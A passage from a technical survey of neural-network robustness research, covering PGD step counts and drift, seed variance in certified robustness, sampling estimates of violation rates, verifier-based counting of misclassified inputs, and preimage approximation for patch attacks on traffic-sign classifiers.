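and the image survives if the result is positive. Suppose the gap starts at 6, the predicted drop is 4, one step achieves a drop of 3, and ten steps of PGD achieve 5. Slack is then 1.5, shortfall is 0.25 and drift is 0.5, which leaves 0.25 units, or a gap of 1. If 200 steps achieve a drop of 6.4, drift rises to 0.85 and the remaining gap becomes −0.1, so the image fails. Only drift has changed, because the other two quantities do not depend on the number of PGD steps.

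Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 reduced survival much more for some encoders than for others. The survival rate of ViT-B/16 fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while that of DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2.0 points. The size of the fall had almost no correlation with survival after 10 steps (Spearman correlation −0.006), but it correlated strongly with median drift after 10 steps (0.811). The correlation with drift was 0.669 when Huang and colleagues measured the fall as the share of survivors that later failed.

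A likely explanation is that drift measures how much an attack gains by changing direction. If the gradient turns as the image moves, one straight step does only part of the possible damage, and further steps add to it. Results from one encoder, DeiT3 ViT-B/16, fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues compared images with similar slack and a similar total drop after 10 steps. Of the images with low shortfall and low drift, 91.7% survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those with high values of both.

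Drift could save a good deal of computing time by helping to choose which encoders to retest with a longer attack. The 10-step attacks took 2.15 GPU-hours for the whole pool, while the 200-step attacks took 41.03. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. If there had been time to retest only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would have found 11 of these 17. Choosing by survival rate would have found five, about as many as choosing at random.

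The method can also show why one repair works better than another. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder Swin-B in two ways. A penalty on local curvature reduced median drift by 1.015 units but also lowered slack by 0.601 units, and survival after 50 steps rose by 7.5 points. Their own method reduced drift by only 0.541 units but preserved the slack, and survival rose by 25.7 points.

It is less clear how useful drift is for robust networks. Four robust encoders in the study lost no images between 10 and 200 steps, mainly because they had much more slack. The perturbations were also very small. In the L∞ version, ε was 0.375/255, about one twenty-first of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A network with some protection at that budget may behave differently, and Huang and colleagues say the method needs testing on more adversarially trained encoders.

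### Networks that differ only in the random seed

Researchers usually compare two training methods by comparing one network from each. But training begins from random weights, so a different random seed produces a different network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found that the seed mattered far more for certified robustness than for accuracy.

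Le and Cao trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST and another ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. They stopped training each network when it reached a test accuracy of 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for frost. A verifier then tried to prove each network robust on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table gives the average share of images certified and the standard deviation across seeds.

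| Dataset | ε | Mean certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points for MNIST and 0.198 for frost, but the best and worst MNIST seeds differed by as much as 83 points in certified robustness.

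Part of this spread comes from measuring a steep curve at a single ε. The mean MNIST score falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in ε, so a seed that shifted every certified margin by 0.001 would change the score at ε = 0.007 by about 30 points. Complete robustness curves for the ten networks would show whether the seeds produce very different networks or similar ones with slightly shifted margins.

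Some of the spread may also come from the verifier. Le and Cao count successful proofs and do not separate images with a known adversarial example from those on which the verifier timed out. Their mean of 22.3% at ε = 0.008 is far below the 93% or more that net and relu_4_1024 reached at 0.012. The networks have different designs, so this comparison is only weak evidence, but some seeds may produce networks that are harder to verify without being easier to attack.

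Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The papers' largest reported gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao argue that gains of this size are unconvincing, because changing the seed can have a larger effect. They trained their networks with ordinary methods, though, and results might vary less with methods designed for certification. Their criticism of single-seed comparisons is still fair, and repeating the training with several seeds would address it.

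Picking the best seed is not reliable. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the correlation between the numbers certified in each half was at least 0.966 for MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 for frost. With only 50 images in each half, a frost network could easily rank above the others because the images happened to suit it.

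## Estimating by sampling how much of a neighbourhood is misclassified

An image's margin does not show how common failures are at that distance or beyond it. The violation rate measures this. It is the probability that the network misclassifies an input drawn at random from the neighbourhood:

violation rate = P(s(X) ≥ 0)

Here X is the random input and s(x) is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, which is the negative of the logit gap. The rate depends on ε and on how X is drawn. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, mostly draw X uniformly, so each input value moves by a random amount between −ε and ε. Other researchers add Gaussian noise.

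Many papers report the complement, the share of random perturbations that the network classifies correctly, and call it probabilistic robustness. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that the term is ambiguous, because some researchers use it for the chance that a random test image has no adversarial example. This report always uses it in the first sense, for random perturbations of a given image.

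### Why random sampling misses what an attack finds

A violation rate can be tiny even when an attack succeeds easily. For example, the linear classifier from the opening section has 3,072 inputs and weights of absolute value 0.01. An image with a logit gap of 0.1 has an L∞ margin of 0.1/30.72, or about 0.83/255, so an attacker needs to change each colour value by only about one brightness level.

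If we draw uniform random changes with ε = 8/255, almost ten times the margin, the changes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in the gap is only 0.01. A failure requires a shift of ten standard deviations, which happens less than once in 10²³ draws, so at a million draws per second we would expect to wait billions of years for the first one.

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate is to draw N random inputs and count the failures. For a small rate p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np), so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100/p samples. For a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, that is a trillion samples. If none of the N samples fails, a researcher can conclude only that the rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

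### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted an older statistical method, adaptive multi-level splitting, to neural networks. It replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 for the score s. An input can reach 0 only by passing every level, so

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level before 0)

If each factor is 0.1, ten of them give 10⁻¹⁰, and a factor of 0.1 is easy to estimate from a few thousand samples. The algorithm chooses the levels as it runs:

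1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the neighbourhood and compute s for each.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top tenth of the inputs reach. Discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving inputs at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy about at random, in up to 1,000 small steps. Reject any step that leaves the neighbourhood or falls below the current level. This spreads the copies out over the region above the level.
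5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs and 30% of the inputs in the last round are misclassified, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷. Each full round requires about ten million evaluations of the network, so estimating a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ takes on the order of 100 million evaluations, compared with a trillion for an accurate estimate by plain sampling.

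When a neighbourhood contains no failures, the level never reaches 0 and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and report the rate as zero. A neighbourhood with a reported rate of zero may still contain failures.

Multi-level splitting was tested against a verifier on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The benchmark has 500 requirements, and a verifier can establish that 172 of them have violations and 328 do not. Multi-level splitting found a violation for all 172 and reported zero for all 328. Plain sampling with ten billion samples per requirement missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per run, while a typical run of multi-level splitting took three seconds.

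On image classifiers, the estimates were checked only against plain sampling. They matched it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a network with about two million parameters trained on CIFAR-100, wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them. The smallest estimates for images are therefore unchecked. They are also the hardest to get right, since CIFAR-10 needed more random steps per round than MNIST, and rarer failures needed more still.

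Webb and colleagues also used the method to track the effect of training. They put an MNIST network through a form of certified training for perturbations up to ε = 0.1 and measured violation rates on 50 test images during training. At ε = 0.1 the network was already mostly robust beforehand. At 0.2 the training lowered the violation rates, but at 0.3 they began to rise after about 20 passes through the data. The certification method could not have detected this because it ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3.

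### Testing the rate against a threshold

A safety requirement may only set a limit on the violation rate, and checking whether the rate is below that limit can take far fewer samples than estimating it. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool for this check. The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an allowed error probability δ. If the true rate is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. There is no guarantee for rates between those two values.

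Under the bound that Baluta and colleagues use, estimating the rate to the required precision would take 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples. This is about 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, whatever the true rate. PROVERO reduces the number of samples by starting with easy comparisons. For θ = 0.1, it first checks whether the rate is near 0 or above 0.1, and then whether it is near 0.1 or close to 1. These possibilities are far enough apart to distinguish with few samples. If neither check is decisive, the tool halves the intervals and tries again. It therefore needs 4,246 samples when the true rate is 0.3, and the full number only when the true rate is very close to θ.

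Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks with about 3,000 to 90,000 hidden units and on five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO needed about 80,000 samples per image for the MNIST networks at the strictest setting, and around 700,000 for the ImageNet networks, which took roughly half an hour. It failed to reach an answer in fewer than 5% of MNIST cases and 2% of ImageNet cases. ERAN, a verifier they ran for comparison, timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half the images once ε exceeded 0.05.

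These answers are weaker than they look. In the strictest MNIST tests θ was 0.0001 but η was 0.001, so a "yes" rules out only misclassification rates above their sum, 0.0011. The ImageNet perturbations were also minute, with an L2 length of at most 14/255. Assuming the usual scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length spread at random over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image changes a typical value by less than a twentieth of a brightness level. The ImageNet runs show that the method can handle large networks, but they are a very mild test of those networks' robustness.

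The threshold test's results correlated surprisingly well with those of ordinary attacks. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest ε at which PROVERO still certified a rate below about 0.001, and compared it with the smallest perturbation an attack needed. Over all the networks, the average correlation was 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises L2 distance. Baluta and colleagues suggest using this ε to compare the robustness of networks without relying on any particular attack. But the averages were only 0.72 and 0.65 for the five ImageNet networks, and each correlation was calculated from only 25 images.

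Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used a similar test to show how far the two kinds of robustness can diverge. The ε in their title is the tolerated violation rate. On a small CIFAR-10 network, ERAN could usually prove safety only for perturbations smaller than 2/255. Yet at 18.49/255, the neighbourhoods of 70% of the test images passed a test for a violation rate of at most 0.1%. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which attacks at 8/255 on popular networks succeeded for almost every image.

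The published formula behind that limit mistakenly uses p(1 − p) as the standard deviation of a single trial, instead of √(p(1 − p)). By the formula, a region with a rate of exactly 0.1% should pass at most one time in a thousand, but it would actually pass about 45% of the time. A region with a rate of 0.2% would pass less than 1% of the time, so the finding still holds with a slightly looser limit.

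The same test can help locate failures. When Huang and colleagues removed 90% of the fives from the MNIST data, the network's accuracy was still 98.66%, but the neighbourhoods with a low violation rate were much smaller around fives than around other digits. They also looked at images that a network misclassifies before any change. For one CIFAR-10 network, about 4% of these images were isolated mistakes, meaning that the network correctly classified more than 99% of the inputs within 52.86/255 of the image.

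### Sampling only where failures are possible

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose combining sampling with a verifier's reasoning. They require that if two inputs drawn from the real-world distribution are close together, the network's outputs must, with high probability, differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

The algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes one input to the combined network. It then works backwards from the outputs that break the requirement, using abstract interpretation, a technique that replaces an exact set of inputs with a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. This produces polyhedra, regions with flat sides, that together contain every violating pair, so pairs outside them need no sampling. The polyhedra also contain some harmless pairs, so sampling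 inside them is still necessary.

The algorithm then estimates the violation rate by importance sampling. It draws pairs from inside the polyhedra, discards those that are too far apart, and checks the rest for violations. It weights each violation by the pair's probability under the real distribution divided by its probability of being drawn. Suppose the polyhedra hold one millionth of the total probability and 3% of the weighted samples are violations. The violation rate is then 3 × 10⁻⁸, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate it. Plain sampling would find a violation only about once in 33 million draws.

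The gain depends on how tightly the polyhedra fit. If they cover half of the input space, the method is little better than plain sampling. Mangal and colleagues published no experiments, and Webb and colleagues had avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of inputs. (On small networks, proof alone can sometimes give an exact rate.)

### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

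For a flat decision boundary, the violation rate under Gaussian noise determines the margin exactly. Let the boundary lie at L2 distance d from the image, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are, and the network errs when it exceeds d. So

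error rate = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, −d/σ must equal −2.33, which puts the boundary 0.23 away. The noise vector as a whole is much longer. Its typical length is σ times the square root of the number of inputs, or 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image.

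Reducing the error rate increases the margin surprisingly little. Cutting the rate from 1% to 10⁻¹⁰ makes random failures a hundred million times rarer but leaves the boundary 0.64 away, less than three times as far as before. An adversarial example therefore still exists at about a ninth of the typical noise length.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested the formula on trained networks, because real decision boundaries are not flat. For each test image, the researchers found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The search stopped at a distance of 1, and PGD can miss closer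 errors, so the agreement is rougher than it appears in the plots.

An ImageNet photograph of a panda shows both the formula's success and its limits. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur, so the error rate for one wrong class is a poor guide to the distance to another.

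A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in noise is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem does not constrain the original image's distance from the nearest error. In principle, a network could misclassify only inputs more than about 5.7 away from the original, just beyond the length of most noise vectors, and still have a 1% error rate. A narrow spike of errors could also reach almost to the original without noticeably changing the rate. Ford and colleagues found that five real networks came close to the theorem's limit, but they also report an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations better than a standard one without doing better in noise.

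Evaluators can also use this link to check for gradient masking. Counting errors in noise requires no gradients, so masking cannot distort the result. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that earlier work had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

Under this argument, adversarial examples can still differ from ordinary mistakes. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task with a known class boundary. Errors on unmodified test images clustered near that boundary, where the images are also hard for people. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to realistic images removed 90% of the adversarial examples, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. This fits Ford and colleagues' account fairly well, since their claim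 is about errors on noisy images.

### Training against random failures

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on both kinds of robustness, using 229 networks and seven datasets. The table gives its results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the average share of uniform random perturbations under which the network still classifies an image correctly, counting only images that it gets right before any change.

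| Training | Unmodified images | AutoAttack | Random, radius 0.03 | Random, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The standard network fails on every image under AutoAttack, but random changes of up to 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, rarely affect it. Adversarial training gives the best result in both columns for random changes, and *PRBench* suggests there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random failures.

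However, the random scores make adversarial training look better than it is, because they cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying each score by the accuracy on unmodified images gives the approximate share of all noisy images that the network classifies correctly. For small random disturbances, adversarial training loses more correct answers than it gains. At radius 0.03, its share is about 84%, compared with about 93% for the standard and noise-trained networks. At radius 0.12, adversarial training does best, with 80% compared with 66% for noise training and 45% for standard training.

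In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive a training method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write the bound in terms of distances between probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving an upper limit on the violation rate equal to the average loss under random noise divided by the lowest loss of any misclassified input. With the cross-entropy loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.69) because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees a violation rate below 1.5%.

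The method trains on attacked inputs but gives less weight to those with the highest loss. These weights offset the attack's bias towards high-loss inputs, so with unlimited samples the method would amount to ordinary training on Gaussian noise. In the reported results, it consistently improves probabilistic robustness. This is a little puzzling because PGD training beat noise training in *PRBench*. One possible explanation is that the attacked inputs keep much of their influence when batches are small.

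### Chance errors and deliberate attacks

Researchers disagree about whether a low violation rate should count as robustness. Mangal and colleagues argue that most networks receive ordinary inputs that nobody has chosen to cause the worst case, and that correctness on every nearby input is too strict a standard for any practical network to meet. A worst-case test also cannot distinguish a network that fails on one neighbouring input in a billion from one that fails on a third of them, which is the difference that matters when the only threats are rain, sensor noise and poor lighting.

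The rarity of failures offers almost no protection against an attacker who can compute gradients. In the linear example, such an attacker needs one step to find a failure that random sampling would take billions of years to hit. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, with an effective adversary, the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are. They also note that failures can occupy a region too small for their method to detect, or one with no volume at all.

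Some situations fall between these two. An attacker who can only submit random variations and see whether they work needs about 1/p attempts on average, so a low rate does help if the system limits the number of attempts. Some defences also depend directly on the rate, such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Baluta and colleagues point out that smoothing works better with a network that has a low violation rate than with one that has a larger margin but fails on most noisy copies.

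Even without an attacker, the violation rate has to be very low when a system makes many decisions. A camera running at 30 frames per second processes about 2.6 million frames a day, so a rate of one in a million would still produce two or three errors daily. That estimate assumes that the sampled noise resembles the disturbances in the camera's images. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and noise training both improved accuracy in noise but made networks much worse in simulated fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85% for the standard network and 55% for the adversarially trained one.

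## Finding every misclassified input in a region by proof

A verifier that works correctly can't miss the rare failures that random sampling misses, because it analyzes whole sets of inputs instead of testing them one at a time. But it usually returns either a proof that the whole region is safe or a single failing input, which doesn't show how much of the region fails. Several research groups have used the same kind of analysis to measure the whole failing set and, in some cases, to map it.

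### Counting failures with a verifier

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count failing inputs with the help of an ordinary verifier. They round the inputs to a fixed number of decimals, so that the region contains a finite number of points, and then apply three steps:

1. Ask the verifier whether the region contains a failing input. If it doesn't, the count for the region is zero.
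2. Otherwise, ask whether the region contains an input that meets the requirement. If it doesn't, every point in the region fails, so add them all to the count.
3. If the region contains both kinds, split it into two equal halves and repeat from step 1 on each half.

The worked example is a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output must not be negative. If inputs are limited to two decimal places, each can take 101 values, so the region has 10,201 points. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, a violation rate of 87.7%.

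Three splits are enough to reach this total. Suppose every point fails when the first input is 0.50 or more, which accounts for 51 × 101 = 5,151 points. In the other half, suppose every point fails when the second input is 0.50 or more, which adds 50 × 51 = 2,550. The remaining block of 50 by 50 points splits into two blocks of 25 by 50. If all the points in one block fail and all those in the other are classified correctly, the 1,250 failures bring the total to 8,951. The count takes 13 queries to the verifier.

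Decision boundaries rarely run parallel to the axes. Along a slanted boundary, the algorithm has to keep halving boxes until they are as small as the grid allows, so the number of verifier queries grows quickly. The verifier must also be complete. Marzari and colleagues warn that an incomplete one can make the count of misclassified inputs too high.

### Why exact counts take so long

Deciding whether a failing input exists is already NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of other search problems that have no known fast method. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the failing inputs is #P-complete, the equivalent for counting problems. Their proof uses a known way of turning a logical formula into a network, in which each assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula becomes exactly one failing input. A fast way to count failing inputs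 would therefore count the solutions of every such formula, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. This is a worst-case result, so failing inputs may still be easy to count in some networks.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate counter, CountingProVe. It samples some failing inputs, splits the region so that about half lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the exact counter can process the remaining region in a fraction of a second, then doubles the resulting count once for every split. The estimate is correct on average even when the splits are uneven, because each failing input has a one-in-two chance of being kept at each split.

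A single run can still be far too high, so the algorithm shrinks each estimate slightly and reports the lowest of 350 runs. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor. Here it implies that one shrunken estimate is too high with probability at most 0.986. The probability that all 350 are too high is below 0.986³⁵⁰, or about 0.8%, so the lowest is a lower limit on the violation rate with more than 99% confidence. Counting the correct inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. (The chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong could be twice as high, about 1.6%.)

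| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Time | Approximate rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network A | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| Random network B | 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13–57.5% | 34 min |
| Random network C | 2 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21–69.1% | 45 min |
| Random network D | 5 | None after 24 hours | | 8.42–13.2% | 122 min |
| Random network E | 10 | None after 24 hours | | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
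| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | None after 24 hours | | 0.45–5.01% | 246 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | None after 24 hours | | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

The two-input networks in the table have only 64 hidden units, and an exact count still took more than three hours. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its 45 networks are a standard test for verifiers. Each has 300 hidden units and five outputs, one for each piece of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "weak left". The requirement in the table is that the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the highest of the five when another aircraft is distant and much slower. An ordinary verifier can show that 34 of the 45 networks break this requirement, but not how often each one does.

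The approximate counts published for five ACAS Xu networks in the main comparison are too imprecise to show which network is safest, although Marzari and colleagues suggest this kind of choice as one use of the method. All five intervals include the range from 2.35% to 3.43%. Plain sampling would give narrower intervals. At a violation rate of 3%, 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point with 99% confidence, and a network this small can process them almost instantly. CountingProVe is also not much help with rare failures, because it reports the lowest of its runs, and a single run that ends in a piece without failures brings the lower limit down to zero. It also lacks the two advantages that proof has over sampling, which are certainty and the location of the failures.

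### Tracing failures back through linear regions

The exact counter locates failures because it produces a list of failing boxes. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that people who want to repair a network by retraining it on its unsafe areas need such a list more than a count. But boxes fit slanted boundaries poorly. In ReLU networks, polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, fit better. Such a network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so within one of these linear regions any decision boundary is flat, and the inputs that the network assigns to a particular class form a polytope.

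Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, give an example with one input and three ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For inputs x between −1 and 2, this network has three linear regions. The output is x from −1 to 0, −x from 0 to 1, and −1 from 1 to 2. Suppose the output must be at least −0.5. Solving this inequality in each region shows that the network fails where x is below −0.5 in the first region, where x is above 0.5 in the second, and everywhere in the third. The failing inputs make up exactly two thirds of the range.

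In larger networks, most of the computation goes into finding the regions. The method in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) passes a box of possible inputs through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer only moves the corners of a set, but a ReLU unit may cut the set into one part where the unit is on and another where it is off. For each piece, the algorithm also stores the corners of the matching polytope in the original input box, and it makes every cut in both the piece and the polytope. If a piece falls partly or wholly in the wrong class at the output, the stored corners show which inputs caused the error.

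The difficulty is that the number of pieces can double at every unit. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier by letting the colour values of one sensitive pixel vary by up to ε while keeping the rest of the image unchanged. The table shows their results for 100 images, with a limit of one hour per image.

| ε | Proven safe | Contains a failure | Timed out | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
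| 0.01 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 1.5 hours |
| 0.05 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 2.1 hours |
| 0.10 | 13 | 83 | 4 | 4.5 hours |
| 0.15 | 5 | 87 | 8 | 6.3 hours |

These failure counts are high for changes to a single pixel, and some of the images may already have been misclassified before the change. The exact method did much better than the alternatives. Four verifiers that enclose the possible outputs in simpler shapes reached no conclusion on any image at ε = 0.10 or above, because the shapes were too loose. Another exact tool ran out of memory.

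Even with only three of the 3,072 input values free to change, one image produced 42,931 pieces at ε = 0.02 and 2.7 million at ε = 0.10. The larger run took 49 minutes. For bigger networks, Yang and colleagues use a faster version that follows both sides of a cut at the most sensitive units and discards one side at the others. This version can find failures but can't rule them out, since a failure may lie in a discarded piece. They used it to search for adversarial examples on VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier, by changing one pixel after another, which took about 25 seconds per pixel.

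SyReNN keeps the problem manageable by examining only lines and flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. On ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed the speeds of both aircraft and the other aircraft's heading, and varied its position. Each of the eight slices they tested contained between 30,769 and 38,965 linear pieces, and SyReNN computed them all in 10 to 13 seconds. DeepPoly, one of the verifiers that use simpler shapes, took more than two minutes on a 100 by 100 grid and gave only a rough map.

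The exact maps showed faults that a single counterexample would not have explained. Pockets of "strong left" and "strong right" appeared inside areas of weaker advice, and a band of "weak left" lay behind the aircraft, where it made little sense. The advice was also asymmetric between left and right. Sotoudeh and Thakur then corrected these faults. For a suitable type of network, correcting the output at the corners of every linear piece also corrects it at all the points in between, so a finite list of corrections can fix the output for infinitely many inputs. But the repair covers only the slice, and the same faults may remain at other speeds and headings.

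### Inner and outer approximations

Listing every linear region is infeasible when dozens of input values can change and the network has thousands of units. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a tool that approximates a preimage, the set of all inputs that the network maps to a chosen set of outputs. It uses simpler sets to bound the preimage from inside and outside. If the chosen outputs are those in which the correct class has the highest logit, the preimage contains every correctly classified input in the region, and the rest of the region is misclassified.

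An inner approximation lies entirely within the preimage, so every input in it is proven to be classified correctly. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage, so every input outside it is proven to be misclassified. Inputs in the outer approximation but not in the inner one are unresolved.

PREMAP2 first works out the lowest and highest signal that each ReLU unit can receive anywhere in the region. If this range does not cross zero, the unit is always on or always off. If it runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit is undecided, and PREMAP2 encloses its output between two straight lines:

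αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here z is the signal and α is any number from 0 to 1. Carrying these lines through the layers gives two linear functions of the input, a lower bound and an upper bound on the logit gap. The network provably classifies an input correctly if the lower bound is at least zero there, and provably misclassifies it if the upper bound is negative.

The lines are often too loose to prove anything, so PREMAP2 also splits on undecided units. In the one-input network from SyReNN, for example, the output must be at least −0.5, and the true preimage runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Over the full input range from −1 to 2, all three units are undecided, and the lower line never rises above −1, so it doesn't prove any input correct.

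Splitting on the unit that receives x separates negative x from positive x. For negative x, every unit is decided and the output is exactly x. For positive x, only the unit that receives x − 1 is undecided, and the lower line is −x. Together, the two halves prove every input from −0.5 to 0.5 correct, so this one split makes the inner approximation exact. The outer approximation still runs from −0.5 to 1, because the upper line for positive x is −x/2. Proving that the inputs between 0.5 and 1 fail requires a second split, on the unit that receives x − 1.

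A real network has too many undecided units to split on all of them, so PREMAP2 uses random samples to choose where to split. It estimates how much of each piece belongs to the true preimage and how much the approximation covers, and picks the piece where the two differ most. Within that piece, it splits on the unit with the highest score, which depends mainly on how much error the straight lines introduce there. The earlier version, PREMAP, chose units that would divide the samples evenly, which worked poorly. PREMAP2 stops when the inner approximation covers 90% of the estimated preimage, or when the outer one is at most 10% too large.

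With 2,000 samples per piece, these volume estimates usually have a 90% confidence interval less than one percentage point wide. An unlucky sample can make the tool stop too early or report the wrong coverage, but it can't put a failing input into the inner approximation, because the proof comes from the linear bounds.

### Patches on traffic signs

Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on patch attacks, in which the attacker completely controls one part of the image, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. They placed rectangles of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels at random in 32 by 32 pixel images and let every pixel in the rectangle take any colour, so between 27 and 108 input values could vary over their whole range.

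The fully connected network had three layers of 300 ReLU units. The convolutional network had fewer weights but about 33,700 ReLU units, 28,800 of them in the first layer. The table gives results for inner approximations on photographs of traffic signs, with a limit of ten minutes on one graphics card. ProbSpec, a rival tool, splits the inputs instead of the units. A case is hard if at least one tool had to split inputs or units.

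| Network | Tool | Finished, all cases | Finished, hard cases | Average time, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 85% | 79% | 109 s |
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 50% | 32% | 310 s |
| Fully connected | ProbSpec | 29% | 4% | 396 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 70% | 68% | 204 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 36% | 30% | 392 s |
| Convolutional | ProbSpec | 13% | 5% | 488 s |

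PREMAP2 more than doubled PREMAP's completion rate in the hard cases. ProbSpec's poor results are to be expected, because halving the range of one input at a time makes little progress when a hundred inputs vary.

A finished run does not prove that the sign is safe from stickers, though. PREMAP2 counts a run as finished once it has proven 90% of the preimage correct, and the unresolved inputs could still include an adversarial patch, and one is all an attacker needs. For a full guarantee, the inner approximation would have to cover every possible pattern in the patch, which is what an ordinary verifier tries to prove.

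PREMAP2 finished 94% of the outer approximations on both networks, but many were trivial. If at least 91% of the patterns leave the decision unchanged, the entire region is within 10% of the right size, so PREMAP2 can return it as the outer approximation without proving any failures. It finished 61% of the hard cases on the fully connected network and 50% on the convolutional one, compared with 4% and 0% for PREMAP.

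The results still help locate failures. Inner approximations took longer to compute when the patch was near the centre of the image, where the sign is, than near the edge. The patch can also have shapes other than a rectangle. In one test, Björklund and colleagues allowed only brightening within a triangle on a stop sign, to imitate a sunbeam.

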